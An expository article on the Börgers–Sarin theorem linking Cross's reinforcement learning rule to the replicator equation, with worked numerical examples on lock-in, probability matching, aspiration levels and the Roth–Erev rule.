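# Reinforcement Learning Rules and the Replicator Equation

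## Reinforcement in one learner and selection in a population, before 1997

The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations. It describes how the make-up of a population changes when some types of individual multiply faster than others. A type's share of the population grows when that type does better than the population's average and shrinks when it does worse. Reinforcement learning rules come from psychology. They describe one individual, such as a rat in a maze or a person in a laboratory, who repeatedly chooses among the same few actions and becomes more likely to repeat an action that has brought a reward.

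In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a simple reinforcement rule, when its steps become very small, follows the path that the replicator equation gives for a population. Their theorem connects two subjects that look different, a change of habit in one learner and births and deaths among many. Both models were old by then, and economists had long had a reason to connect them.

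### Games, payoffs and strategies

In game theory, a game is a situation where several players each choose an action, and each player's payoff, a number that measures their result, depends on what everyone chose. A mixed strategy, written x, lists the probability that a player chooses each action, with x_i the probability of action i. A player who always takes the same action uses a pure strategy.

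The Prisoner's Dilemma is a small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.9 and the cooperator gets 0.1. A player therefore does better by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (0.9 rather than 0.6) or defects (0.2 rather than 0.1). This makes cooperation a dominated action, meaning that some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The only one in this game is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

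### How unequal growth becomes the replicator equation

Game theory is not needed for the first half of the derivation. Suppose a population contains several types, with n_i individuals of type i and N individuals in all, so that type i has the share x_i = n_i/N. Each type grows exponentially at its own rate r_i, which means that dn_i/dt = r_i n_i. The whole population then grows at the average rate r̄, in which each type's rate counts in proportion to its share. A share is a fraction whose top and bottom both change, and the ordinary rule for differentiating a fraction gives

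dx_i/dt = x_i (r_i − r̄).

In a population of 1,000, type A has 600 members and grows at 10% a year, while type B has 400 and grows at 30%. The average growth rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, so B's share rises at a rate of 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.18) = 0.048 a year, and A's share falls at the same rate. After a tenth of a year there are about 606 of A and 412 of B, so B's share has risen from 40% to about 40.5%, in line with that rate. Type A loses share even though it is growing, because it grows more slowly than the average. If every type's growth rate went up by the same amount, the shares would change exactly as before.

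The game enters when the growth rates depend on who else is around. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, assumed that each individual plays one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and they let the growth rate of strategy i equal its payoff u_i against the current population. With ū for the population's average payoff, the equation becomes

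dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū).

This is the replicator equation. Because of the factor x_i in front of the bracket, common types change share faster than rare ones with the same advantage. A type with a share of zero stays at zero however well it would have done, so this kind of selection cannot introduce new types.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.35 on average, defectors 0.55, and the population as a whole 0.45. Under the replicator equation, the cooperators' share then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.45) = −0.05. The share keeps falling towards zero, and the average payoff falls with it, from 0.45 towards 0.2. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, uses the same game to warn against assuming that selection must improve the average. Each defector earns more than the cooperator it replaces, but leaves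 its opponents worse off.

Biologists had already defined an evolutionarily stable state as one in which any small group of deviants would earn less than the rest of the population. That definition doesn't describe how a population changes over time, so in 1978 Taylor and Jonker asked whether a population knocked slightly away from such a state would return. Under the continuous equation it does, given a mild technical condition. It may not when the population changes in separate generations, so the size of the steps can decide the outcome even in a model without learners. Their counterexample resembles rock–paper–scissors with a small penalty for meeting the same strategy. The even mixture of the three strategies is evolutionarily stable, and the continuous path spirals slowly into it. But a population that moves in jumps lands a little outside that path each time, and when the penalty is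 small these errors outweigh the weak inward pull. After one circuit the population is farther from the even mixture than when it started.

Two remarks in the same paper allow for a theory of learning. Taylor and Jonker say at the outset that successful strategies may spread because their users have more offspring or because individuals switch to whatever is doing well. They also point out that the numbers x_i can be either the shares of fixed types or the overall frequencies with which players who mix use each strategy, and that the mathematics is the same in both cases. But they do not provide a theory of learning, and their derivation covers only the offspring case. Showing that people who switch also follow the replicator equation would require specifying how they switch and deriving the equation again from that rule.

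### From the law of effect to Cross's rule

Psychologists had specified how individuals switch well before this. Weibull traces the idea to the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from his animal experiments of 1898. The law holds that choices that have led to good outcomes become more likely. This describes only a tendency and cannot be tested in detail. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller expressed it mathematically in a 1951 article and a 1955 book.

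In their models, what an animal has learned so far consists entirely of its current probabilities of responding in one way or another. Each trial ends with an event, such as food or no food, and each kind of event has its own formula for changing the probabilities. For a response with probability p the formula has the shape

new p = αp + (1 − α)λ.

Here λ is the value towards which the event pulls the probability, and α is the fraction of the old value that remains. If food in the left arm of a maze has λ = 1 and α = 0.9, a rat's chance of going left rises from 50% to 55% after one rewarded trip and 59.5% after two. The new probability is a linear function of the old one, and *Foundations of Linear Models*, a text from the same school, takes that linearity as its basic assumption. In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, Bush and Mosteller (1953) applied the scheme to verbal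 learning, to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, to rats rewarded in a T-shaped maze and to people choosing between two options. They also singled out the special case in which one of two events has no effect on the probabilities.

The ambitions of the time were large. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, a paper from the RAND Corporation, proposed to treat the numbers in such formulas as physical constants of the organism, on a par with its mass. If a rat's constants and a man's could be estimated reliably from one experiment, Flood suggested, a good test would be to predict how much each would win when the two played a game together. So the thought of putting these learners into games is almost as old as the models. (The constants did not have to be constant, of course, and Flood saw that the model could hardly be refuted if they turned out to vary.)

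Economists were slower to take an interest. Suppes and Carlsmith (1962), in *Experimental Analysis of a Duopoly Situation*, built a theory of competition between two sellers out of mathematical learning theory and remarked that economists would very likely not take it too seriously. A decade later Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied a learning model of the same family to firms and markets. The version that Börgers and Sarin later took from Cross makes the size of the payoff govern the size of the change. Suppose the learner chooses action k and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. Then

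x_k becomes x_k + θu(1 − x_k), and every other x_j becomes x_j − θu x_j.

This is Cross's rule. The step size θ scales how much a single experience can change the learner's probabilities. In Bush and Mosteller's terms, the chosen action has λ = 1 and α = 1 − θu, so a larger payoff reduces the weight on the old probability.

For example, a learner with step size θ = 0.1 chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It chooses the second and receives a payoff of u = 0.8, so θu = 0.08. The second action's probability moves 8% of the way to 1, from 0.3 to 0.356. The other two probabilities each fall by 8%, to 0.46 and 0.184. The three still add up to 1, and the first action is still 2.5 times as likely as the third, because the learner has learned nothing about either.

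Under Cross's rule, the learner keeps no record of past payoffs beyond its current probabilities, and it doesn't need to know the game or that other players exist. Most people find it odd at first that no payoff lowers the probability of the action that earned it. Had the second action paid only 0.1, its probability would still have risen, to 0.307. Weibull notes that every choice is reinforcing under this rule, and that its payoffs cannot be utilities in the usual sense of decision theory. Such utilities have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them should change nothing. The constant cancels in the replicator equation, where only differences from the average matter, but in a single step of Cross's rule a positive constant moves the learner farther towards the action it has just taken.

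Engineers were meanwhile studying nearly the same thing in learning automata, devices that choose among actions at random, observe the response of an unknown environment and adjust their probabilities accordingly. Mikhail Tsetlin began work on such devices in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) gave the field its name and its first survey. One of the standard schemes, linear reward-inaction, moves the chosen action's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a success and leaves the probabilities unchanged after a failure. This is Cross's rule when the payoff can only be 1 or 0, and the special case of Bush and Mosteller's rule in which failure has no effect. On average, an automaton whose action succeeds with probability u moves exactly as far as a learner under Cross's rule who receives a payoff of u every time.

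Any single step depends on which action the learner happened to choose and, in a game, on what the other players happened to do. In the example above, the learner could have ended up with any of three sets of probabilities, one for each action. The expected motion is the average change in the probabilities over all such possibilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring. It depends only on the learner's current state, so it can be compared with the replicator equation, which also gives a direction of change for every state. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) matches a population to a single agent, and the frequencies of types in the population to the frequencies of the agent's actions.

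### What economists wanted from selection

Economic theory usually treats firms and consumers as maximisers. Firms choose whatever brings the most profit, and consumers choose whatever they like best among the things they can afford. Economists did not think that people solve equations to make these choices, and by the middle of the twentieth century they wanted to defend the assumption without supposing that people do, so they turned to selection.

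Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, took the idea to its extreme by first assuming no foresight at all. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a few hours later, although no traveller has reasoned about anything. Markets select firms in a similar way. If wages rise and no employer adjusts its workforce, the firms that happened to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average surviving firm will look as if it had responded to the rise.

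Alchian was careful not to overstate what this shows. Survival requires positive profits, and these go to whoever is better than the actual competition, so Alchian writes that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." A long record of success doesn't prove skill either. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone.

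In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. He compared them to leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had worked out how to catch the most sunlight, and to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the path of the ball. Firms may actually decide by habit or chance, but in his account those that happen to act like maximisers prosper and expand, while the others lose resources and eventually disappear. Friedman saw this natural selection as a reason to trust the maximising hypothesis, alongside its record of successful predictions.

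According to the as-if claim, agents in a given class of situations make the choices that would maximise some quantity, such as expected profit, given the options open to them. The claim does not specify how they arrive at those choices. Börgers, in *On the Relevance of Learning and Evolution to Economic Theory* (1996), reads the whole hypothesis of rationality this way, as the claim that behaviour can be interpreted as the solution to some optimisation problem, whether or not anyone consciously solved it. The claim has real content only when the quantity is named beforehand, because it excludes very little if the quantity may be picked after the behaviour has been seen.

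Selection among firms does not guarantee the most profitable outcome, and the replicator equation makes it fairly easy to see why. A type with no share at the start never appears, so the best practice can win only if some firm already uses it. Alchian made the same point about actions that nobody has tried. Where firms affect one another's profits, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the types that spread are those that do better than the current average, and their spread may lower everyone's profits. Consumers raise a separate difficulty, because a household can make poor purchases for decades without going out of existence.

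For households, and for most decisions inside firms, selection would have to take place among one agent's own actions. Weibull describes an economist who, when a sceptical friend presses him, appeals to trial and error as well as to market forces. Poor choices supposedly drop out of a person's repertoire as poor firms drop out of a market. Alchian had declined to accept the trial-and-error part of this argument. He wrote that a nearsighted grasshopper that only climbs will reach the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it might first have to go down. If conditions keep changing, it cannot tell whether its last hop was an improvement. Alchian concluded that success in the economic system comes from many simultaneous trials, and that an individual's search could not be relied on to converge.

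Weibull's sceptic then asks why nobody proves this justification. A proof would need an explicit learning process, and there were good reasons to want one. John Nash had suggested in his doctoral thesis that players might reach an equilibrium by accumulating experience of which strategies do well, without needing to understand the game, but he had not said how they would adjust. Experiments and field evidence showed people behaving rationally in some situations and not in others, and Börgers argued that only studying the processes that produce rational behaviour could explain the difference. He also thought that economists had borrowed too freely from biology. Strategies in a market do not literally reproduce, so an evolutionary model in economics must be shorthand for learning or imitation. According to Börgers, the most popular models could be read that way only by assuming very special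 learning rules, and many equally plausible rules did not fit.

If a learner who follows Cross's rule changes as a population does under selection, then the results about the replicator equation that biologists and economists had been collecting since 1978 can also help us understand how one person learns by trial and error. This help was badly needed, because experimenters had used reinforcement models for decades, but Weibull wrote in 1998 that little was known about their general mathematical properties.

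## The 1997 theorem that small reinforcement steps follow the replicator equation

A learner who follows Cross's rule never calculates what another action would have earned or what it earns on average, but the replicator equation depends on u_i − ū, the difference between an action's payoff and the average payoff. Börgers and Sarin, who first circulated their paper in London in 1993, connected the rule to the equation by averaging over the learner's choices.

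### The average step

We consider how one round changes x_i, the probability of action i, given the learner's current probabilities. We write u_i for the mean payoff of action i.

With probability x_i the learner chooses action i, and x_i then rises by θu_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_j it chooses some other action j, and x_i then falls by θu_j x_i on average. Weighting each change by its probability gives

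expected change in x_i = x_i θu_i(1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j θu_j x_i.

Every term contains θ and x_i, so both can come out in front:

expected change in x_i = θx_i [u_i − x_i u_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_j u_j].

The last two terms in the bracket add up to the learner's average payoff, ū = Σ_j x_j u_j, with a minus sign. So

expected change in x_i = θx_i (u_i − ū).

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, multiplied by the step size.

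The average payoff enters the equation through the losses. Each time the learner chooses another action, action i loses a fraction of its probability that grows with the other action's payoff. The rule can therefore work even though no payoff ever lowers the probability of the action that earned it. An action that pays 0.1 gains a little probability when chosen and loses some when the learner chooses anything else. If the other actions pay more, the losses outweigh the gains on average.

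Payoffs may be random. The change is proportional to the payoff, so only the mean payoff affects the expected motion, and a sure 0.5 has the same effect as a fair coin toss between 1 and 0. If the change were proportional to the square of the payoff, the same algebra would produce a replicator equation whose fitness is the mean of the squared payoff. The coin toss would then have a fitness of 0.5 and the sure payoff a fitness of 0.25.

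Suppose action A has payoff 0.8 and action B has payoff 0.4. The learner starts with probability x = 0.5 of choosing A and has step size θ = 0.1. If it chooses A, x rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. If it chooses B, x falls to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.48. Each happens half the time, so the mean new value of x is 0.51, a gain of 0.01. The formula gives the same gain, since ū = 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.01.

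After one round, half of the learners are at 0.54 and half are at 0.48, so none is at the mean of 0.51. Each is 0.03 from the mean, which is three times the average gain. So the algebra alone does not show that any particular learner follows the replicator equation.

### Why the noise vanishes

Smaller steps improve the approximation only over many rounds. In a single round at x = 0.5, the average gain is 0.1θ and the typical deviation from it is 0.3θ, so the deviation is three times the gain whatever θ is.

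Gains in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of steps. Deviations partly cancel because each one averages zero whatever happened before. Their variances therefore add, and the typical total deviation after k steps is only about √k times that of one step. While x stays near 0.5, the learner gains about 0.1θk in k steps, with a scatter of about 0.3θ√k.

Suppose that one unit of time contains 1/θ steps. With θ = 0.1, x rises by about 0.1 over the ten steps in one unit, with a scatter of about 0.095, so chance still affects x as much as payoffs do. With θ = 0.001, x again rises by about 0.1 over the thousand steps in one unit, but the scatter is only about 0.0095. In general, one step has a variance of order θ², and a time t contains t/θ steps, so the total variance is of order θ² × t/θ = θt. This variance goes to zero as θ does, while the average movement stays the same.

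Early deviations also affect later steps, because a learner who has drifted off the path has different probabilities, and therefore a different expected motion, than one still on it. The resulting gap can grow, but no faster than exponentially in t, at a rate set by the payoffs. Over a fixed stretch of time, this growth multiplies the errors by at most a fixed factor, so small enough steps keep the gap small.

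*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the theorem in full. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then as the step size θ goes to 0 and time is rescaled by 1/θ, the learning process converges over any fixed finite horizon to the solution of the replicator equation. For any finite stretch of time and any margin of error, a small enough step size will very probably keep the learner within that margin of the solution throughout.

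Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) state in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* that the learner's trajectory converges to that of the replicator equation as the step size goes to 0. This shorter version of the theorem omits the rescaling of time and the horizon. Without the rescaling, a learner who takes a hundred steps of vanishing size stays where it started. The horizon matters because keeping the learner near the path for longer may require a smaller step size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a learner who keeps one step size forever, and such a learner may lock in to the worse action.

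In the example the limit path can be written down exactly. With two actions, u_A − ū equals (1 − x)(0.8 − 0.4), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x).

The odds x/(1 − x) then grow exponentially at rate 0.4. Starting from even odds, x is about 0.60 at t = 1, 0.88 at t = 5 and 0.98 at t = 10 (100 steps when θ = 0.1). If A instead begins with a probability of 0.01, the path needs about 11.5 units of time to reach 0.5, because the learner rarely tries A at first and so has few chances to reinforce it.

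Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) summarise the proof in their survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. They write Cross's rule without a separate step size, which amounts to setting θ = 1, then compute the average change and let the steps become infinitely small. Their summary omits the argument about noise, but they also simulated pairs of Cross learners with steps of 0.001 in three games and report that the learners' paths followed the replicator equation precisely.

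### A population of ideas

The theorem pairs each quantity in the learner with one in a population. The table extends Bloembergen and colleagues' list of these pairs.

| One learner | One population |
|---|---|
| Probability of choosing an action | Share of a type |
| Expected payoff of the action | Fitness of the type |
| Learner's average payoff | Average fitness |
| Average over many rounds in succession | Average over many individuals at once |
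| Step size going to 0 | Population size going to infinity |

The argument rests mostly on matching an average over individuals in a population with an average over a learner's rounds. In a large population, thousands of individuals of each type can meet opponents at once, so luck averages out. A learner can try only one action per round, but if its steps are small, its probabilities hardly change over a hundred rounds. Those rounds then work like a sample of a hundred individuals from a population whose proportions are fixed.

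In a passage quoted in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016), Börgers and Sarin write that people are usually not committed to one way of behaving. Several are present in a person's mind at once, and experience determines which of them predominate. They compare changes in this "population of ideas" to biological evolution. Their working paper models both learning and biological evolution, and shows that the evolutionary model has the replicator equation as its continuous-time limit. The abstract of the published version describes the learning result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

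Nicole and colleagues modeled each player's mind as a finite population of ideas. In the version without forgetting, their process draws two ideas at random from one player's mind and one from the opponent's. Both of the player's ideas face the opponent's idea, and a copy of one may then replace the other, with a probability that increases with the difference between their payoffs. As the number of ideas in each mind grows, the ideas' shares come to follow the replicator equation.

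This process needs more information than Cross's rule, even though the two have the same average motion. The player has to know what both ideas would have earned against the same opponent, whereas a Cross learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. In a finite population, even a good idea can die out by chance, but under the replicator equation a positive share never falls to zero in finite time.

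### Two learners make two populations

In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other player does. Suppose that player 1 chooses action i with probability x_i, player 2 chooses action j with probability y_j, and player 1 then receives a_ij. If the players choose independently in each round, action i earns Σ_j a_ij y_j on average. The calculation for a single learner applies to player 1 with this average payoff as u_i, and the same method applies to player 2. The limit is a pair of linked replicator equations, one for x and one for y.

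Each player thus corresponds to a separate population and never meets a copy of itself. Nicole and colleagues point out that the single-population equation therefore has no natural interpretation as learning by two players. Taylor and Jonker's result about returning to an evolutionarily stable state was for a single population, so it doesn't automatically apply to a pair of learners.

A game that Garrido-Merchán uses shows how much can change. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight, and each gets −1 on average after injuries. A hawk takes the whole 2 from a dove, which gets 0, and two doves get 1 each. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 3 makes the payoffs suitable for Cross's rule and changes only the speed of the path. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability y, hawk then earns (1 − 2y)/3 more than dove.

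In one population, y is the population's own share of hawks. Hawks do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at half hawks, and this mixture is evolutionarily stable. With two learners, y is the other learner's probability of playing hawk, and the even mixture is unstable. Suppose the first learner plays hawk with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4. The first earns more as a hawk and moves towards hawk. That makes dove better for the second, whose move towards dove makes hawk better still for the first. They end up as one hawk and one dove. The limit path leads to the even mixture only if the two start with exactly equal probabilities, and even then the smallest random difference pushes them off it.

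The paths in Bloembergen and colleagues' simulations differ in shape from game to game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners move towards defection. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare always gives a payoff of 3, while hunting stag gives 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 1 if not. When both players start with the same probability of hunting stag, they move towards stag if that probability is above 2/3 and towards hare if it is below. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the limit path circles the equilibrium without approaching it.

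A learner on a path of this kind can easily be mistaken for one that has settled if only its average payoff is recorded. Garrido-Merchán computed such a path for rock–paper–scissors, starting from probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The product of the three probabilities stays constant along the path, so the path is a closed loop. Two learners who start with the same probabilities would move around this loop together, and each would average a payoff of zero at every point even though their probabilities keep changing.

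### What the result needs

Requiring payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 keeps the probabilities in that range too. The algebra for the average step also works with negative payoffs, but an individual step can then make a probability negative. If an action with probability 0.05 is chosen and yields a payoff of −1, then with θ = 0.1 its new probability would be 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.045.

Adding a constant to all payoffs does not change the limit path, but it does change how small the steps must be for the learner to stay close to that path. Subtracting 0.4 from both payoffs in the earlier example gives A a payoff of 0.4 and B a payoff of 0. At x = 0.5 the average gain is still 0.1θ, but the typical deviation from it falls from 0.3θ to 0.1θ. When all payoffs are large, the learner moves a long way after every choice, good or bad, and most of that movement cancels out.

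The derivation also assumes that an action's mean payoff depends only on the current probabilities. If choosing an action today uses up a resource that would have paid tomorrow, u_i depends on the state of the resource, and one equation per learner is not enough. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) traces its field back to Börgers and Sarin and notes that most of the work following them studied games in which actions do not change the environment.

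Learning rules other than Cross's can also lead to the replicator equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) lists several reinforcement schemes that do, including the Börgers–Sarin model, which it treats as a version of Cross's model in which the learner keeps no scores apart from its probabilities. Exponential weights, which does keep scores, has the same limit.

### When failures push an action down

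Unlike Cross's rule, Bush and Mosteller's scheme allows bad outcomes to lower the probability of the response that led to them. Börgers and Sarin show in a working paper that the limit then includes a second effect, which they call probability matching, although the replicator process remains an important part of it.

A simple reward-and-penalty rule is enough to derive it. There are again two actions, but now each can only succeed or fail. A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. After a success the chosen action's probability moves a fraction θ of the way towards 1, and after a failure it moves a fraction θ of the way towards 0. With x for the probability of A, one round can go in four ways:

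| Event | Probability | Change in x |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.8x | +θ(1 − x) |
| A fails | 0.2x | −θx |
| B succeeds | 0.4(1 − x) | −θx |
| B fails | 0.6(1 − x) | +θ(1 − x) |

The successes together contribute 0.8x × θ(1 − x) − 0.4(1 − x) × θx = 0.4θx(1 − x). This is the replicator motion from before. The failures contribute θ[0.6(1 − x)² − 0.2x²]. Adding the two and simplifying gives

expected change in x = θ(0.6 − 0.8x).

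This is positive below x = 0.75, zero at 0.75 and negative above it. In the limit of small steps, the learner approaches 0.75 and stays there, choosing the worse action a quarter of the time. It succeeds in 70% of rounds, whereas always choosing A would succeed in 80%.

The failures hold the learner back because their effect depends on how often it chooses each action. A fails less often per attempt, but the more often the learner chooses A, the larger A's share of the failures. At x = 0.75, each action fails in 15% of all rounds (0.75 × 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.6), and when successes are also counted, the pushes away from A balance the pushes towards it. In a population under the replicator equation, by contrast, the better type keeps spreading however common it becomes.

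The name fits a common experiment especially well. Suppose a person guesses in each round which of two lamps will light up, and the left one does so 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Under the same rule, the expected motion stops where the learner guesses left 70% of the time, matching the frequency of the left lamp. The learner is then right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds, although always guessing left would be right in 70%.

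Penalties speed up early learning. From x = 0.5, the reward-and-penalty learner's limit path reaches 0.64 at t = 1, compared with 0.60 under Cross's rule with payoffs 0.8 and 0.4. By t = 3 it has fallen behind, at 0.73 compared with 0.77. Smaller penalties bring the resting point closer to 1. If a failure moves the probability only a tenth as far as a success does, the resting point rises from 0.75 to about 0.95, but any penalty keeps it below 1 as long as A sometimes fails.

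### Aspirations that move

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, gave the learner an aspiration level that determines whether a payoff counts as good or bad. A payoff above this level reinforces the action, and a payoff below it discourages the learner from repeating the action. The level moves over time towards the payoffs the learner receives.

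Their main finding is that such adjustment may improve long-run performance, because it can stop the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best action it has. The difficulty is easy to reproduce with the sure payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, if the size of each change is proportional to the distance between payoff and aspiration. Suppose first that the learner always hopes for 1. Both actions disappoint it, A by 0.2 and B by 0.6. The expected change in the probability of A is

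θ[0.6(1 − x)² − 0.2x²],

which is zero at about x = 0.63. This learner goes on choosing B more than a third of the time, although A pays twice as much in every single round, because it is never satisfied with A.

If the aspiration can move, one that starts at 1 falls until it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, because no payoff exceeds 0.8. From then on, A's payoff is always above the aspiration and B's is always below it. Every round therefore raises the probability of A, whichever action the learner takes, and the expected motion carries that probability to 1.

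An aspiration that is too low does less harm to the expected motion. If it stays fixed at 0.3, both payoffs exceed it, and the constant cancels in the average as before, so the expected motion is the same as under Cross's rule. However, the learner raises the probability of B every time it tries B, which it would not do with an aspiration between the two payoffs.

A moving aspiration helps less when payoffs are random. Suppose again that each action yields either 1 or 0, with A yielding 1 in 80% of rounds and B in 40%. The aspiration settles near the learner's average payoff, which is between 0 and 1, so every payoff of 0 falls below it, even when the action was A. Under the same simple rule, the expected motion comes to rest with A at a probability of about 0.69, lower than the 0.75 of the learner whose rewards and penalties were equally strong. Although the aspiration has adjusted to A's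 average payoff, the learner still reacts to each payoff separately and treats a failure of the best action like a failure of a bad one.

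## Where the learner ends up with constant and with shrinking steps, 1993–2005

Börgers and Sarin's theorem covers only a fixed period of time, so it does not show where a learner with a constant step size ends up. If action A always gives a payoff of 0.8 and action B always gives 0.4, the replicator path leads to A from any starting probability of A above zero, but a learner using Cross's rule sometimes ends up choosing B forever.

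### Lock-in under a constant step

Suppose that θ = 1 and the learner starts by choosing A with probability 0.5. Each choice of B removes 40% of A's remaining probability. After n choices of B in a row, A has probability 0.5 × 0.6^n, so the learner chooses B yet again with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6^n. The chance that it chooses B in every round for ever is the product of these numbers over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

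0.5 × 0.7 × 0.82 × 0.892 × … ≈ 0.217.

An infinite product of numbers between 0 and 1 is positive when the amounts by which its factors fall short of 1 have a finite sum. Here that sum is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.18 + … = 1.25. The product is about 0.22, so more than a fifth of these learners never try the better action.

Others try A a few times and still end up with B. This is called lock-in, meaning convergence to always choosing one action. Here the learner is certain to lock in to either A or B. The probability of A never falls on average, and by a standard theorem, a bounded quantity with this property converges. It cannot settle between 0 and 1, because there the learner keeps choosing both actions and every choice moves the probability by an amount that does not shrink.

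The chance of lock-in on B also has an upper limit. Let x be the probability of A. For these payoffs, the average of e^(−1.99x/θ) never rises from one round to the next, whatever the step size. This expression equals 1 when x is 0 and is smallest when x is 1, so if lock-in on B were too likely, the final average would exceed the starting value. Starting from x = 0.5, the chance of lock-in on B is therefore at most a/(1 + a), where a = e^(−0.995/θ).

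| Step size θ | Chance of choosing B in every round | Upper limit on the chance of lock-in on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000045 | 0.000048 |

The risk falls roughly exponentially as 1/θ grows, so the finite-horizon theorem and lock-in are compatible. But how small θ must be to keep the risk low depends on the starting point. If A starts at a probability of 0.01 and θ = 0.1, the probability that the learner chooses B for ever is about 0.78. With θ = 0.01, it is still about 0.08.

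In a game, lock-in can leave the players in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from before, with both players starting at even odds and θ = 1. Mutual cooperation pays 0.6, so each round of it removes 60% of each player's remaining probability of defecting. Both players cooperate in every round for ever with probability 0.12, although each would earn more by defecting. The corresponding figure for mutual defection, the only equilibrium, is below 0.003, because a payoff of 0.2 removes the alternative much more slowly. (Many other sequences of play also end in defection, so these two figures do not give the odds of the final outcomes.)

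Lock-in happens in every game under this rule. *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice* (Ianni, 2002) reports Börgers and Sarin's result that players with a constant step eventually settle on pure strategies with probability one, and that they can reach any combination of pure strategies from any mixed starting point. In Matching Pennies, the limit path circles forever, but if even a loss gives a positive payoff, players with a constant step eventually stop at a pair of pure strategies where one player loses every round. The loser would gain by switching, but its probability of switching has gone to zero.

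### The Roth–Erev rule

Under Cross's rule, the thousandth experience can move a learner as far as the first. Psychologists had long observed that learning curves start steep and flatten later, a pattern they called the power law of practice. In 1995, the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev introduced a learning rule with this property to explain behaviour in experimental games.

For each action i, the learner has a positive number q_i, called the action's propensity. It chooses action i with probability x_i = q_i/Q, where Q is the sum of all propensities. When it chooses action k and receives a payoff u, it adds u to q_k and leaves the other propensities unchanged. Payoffs must be positive, because otherwise a propensity could become negative. Ianni describes the rule as an urn containing balls of a different colour for each action. The learner draws a ball, takes the corresponding action,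 returns the ball and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff.

After a choice of action k, its probability becomes (q_k + u)/(Q + u), which we can rewrite as

x_k + [u/(Q + u)] (1 − x_k).

Every other probability shrinks by the fraction u/(Q + u). This is Cross's rule with θu replaced by u/(Q + u), so the step size is about 1/Q. Q increases by the payoff in every round, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds n, and the steps shrink roughly as 1/n. Large initial propensities make even the first steps small. A learner that starts with a propensity of 100 for each of two actions has an initial step size of about 0.005.

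When Q is large compared with one payoff, replacing Q + u by Q changes the step only by an amount of order 1/Q². The averaging over choices then goes through as it did for Cross's rule:

expected change in x_i ≈ x_i (u_i − ū)/Q.

With both propensities at 100 and payoffs of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the approximation gives an average gain of 0.0005 in the probability of choosing A, and the exact value is about 0.000497. The approximation is poor when both propensities are 1, giving 0.05 when the exact value is 0.030.

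With shrinking steps, a learner that starts with propensities of 1 and 1 has zero chance of locking in to B, meaning choosing it for ever. If it chooses B every time, then after n rounds B's propensity is 1 + 0.4n while A's is still 1, so A's probability is 1/(2 + 0.4n). These probabilities fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, which makes the chance of never trying A zero. After 100 rounds, about one learner in 6,000 has still never tried A, and this fraction keeps falling towards zero.

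That calculation rules out only an unbroken run of B. A learner could still try A infinitely often while its probability of choosing A goes to zero. Economists took about a decade to rule this out, and several of their attempted proofs were faulty.

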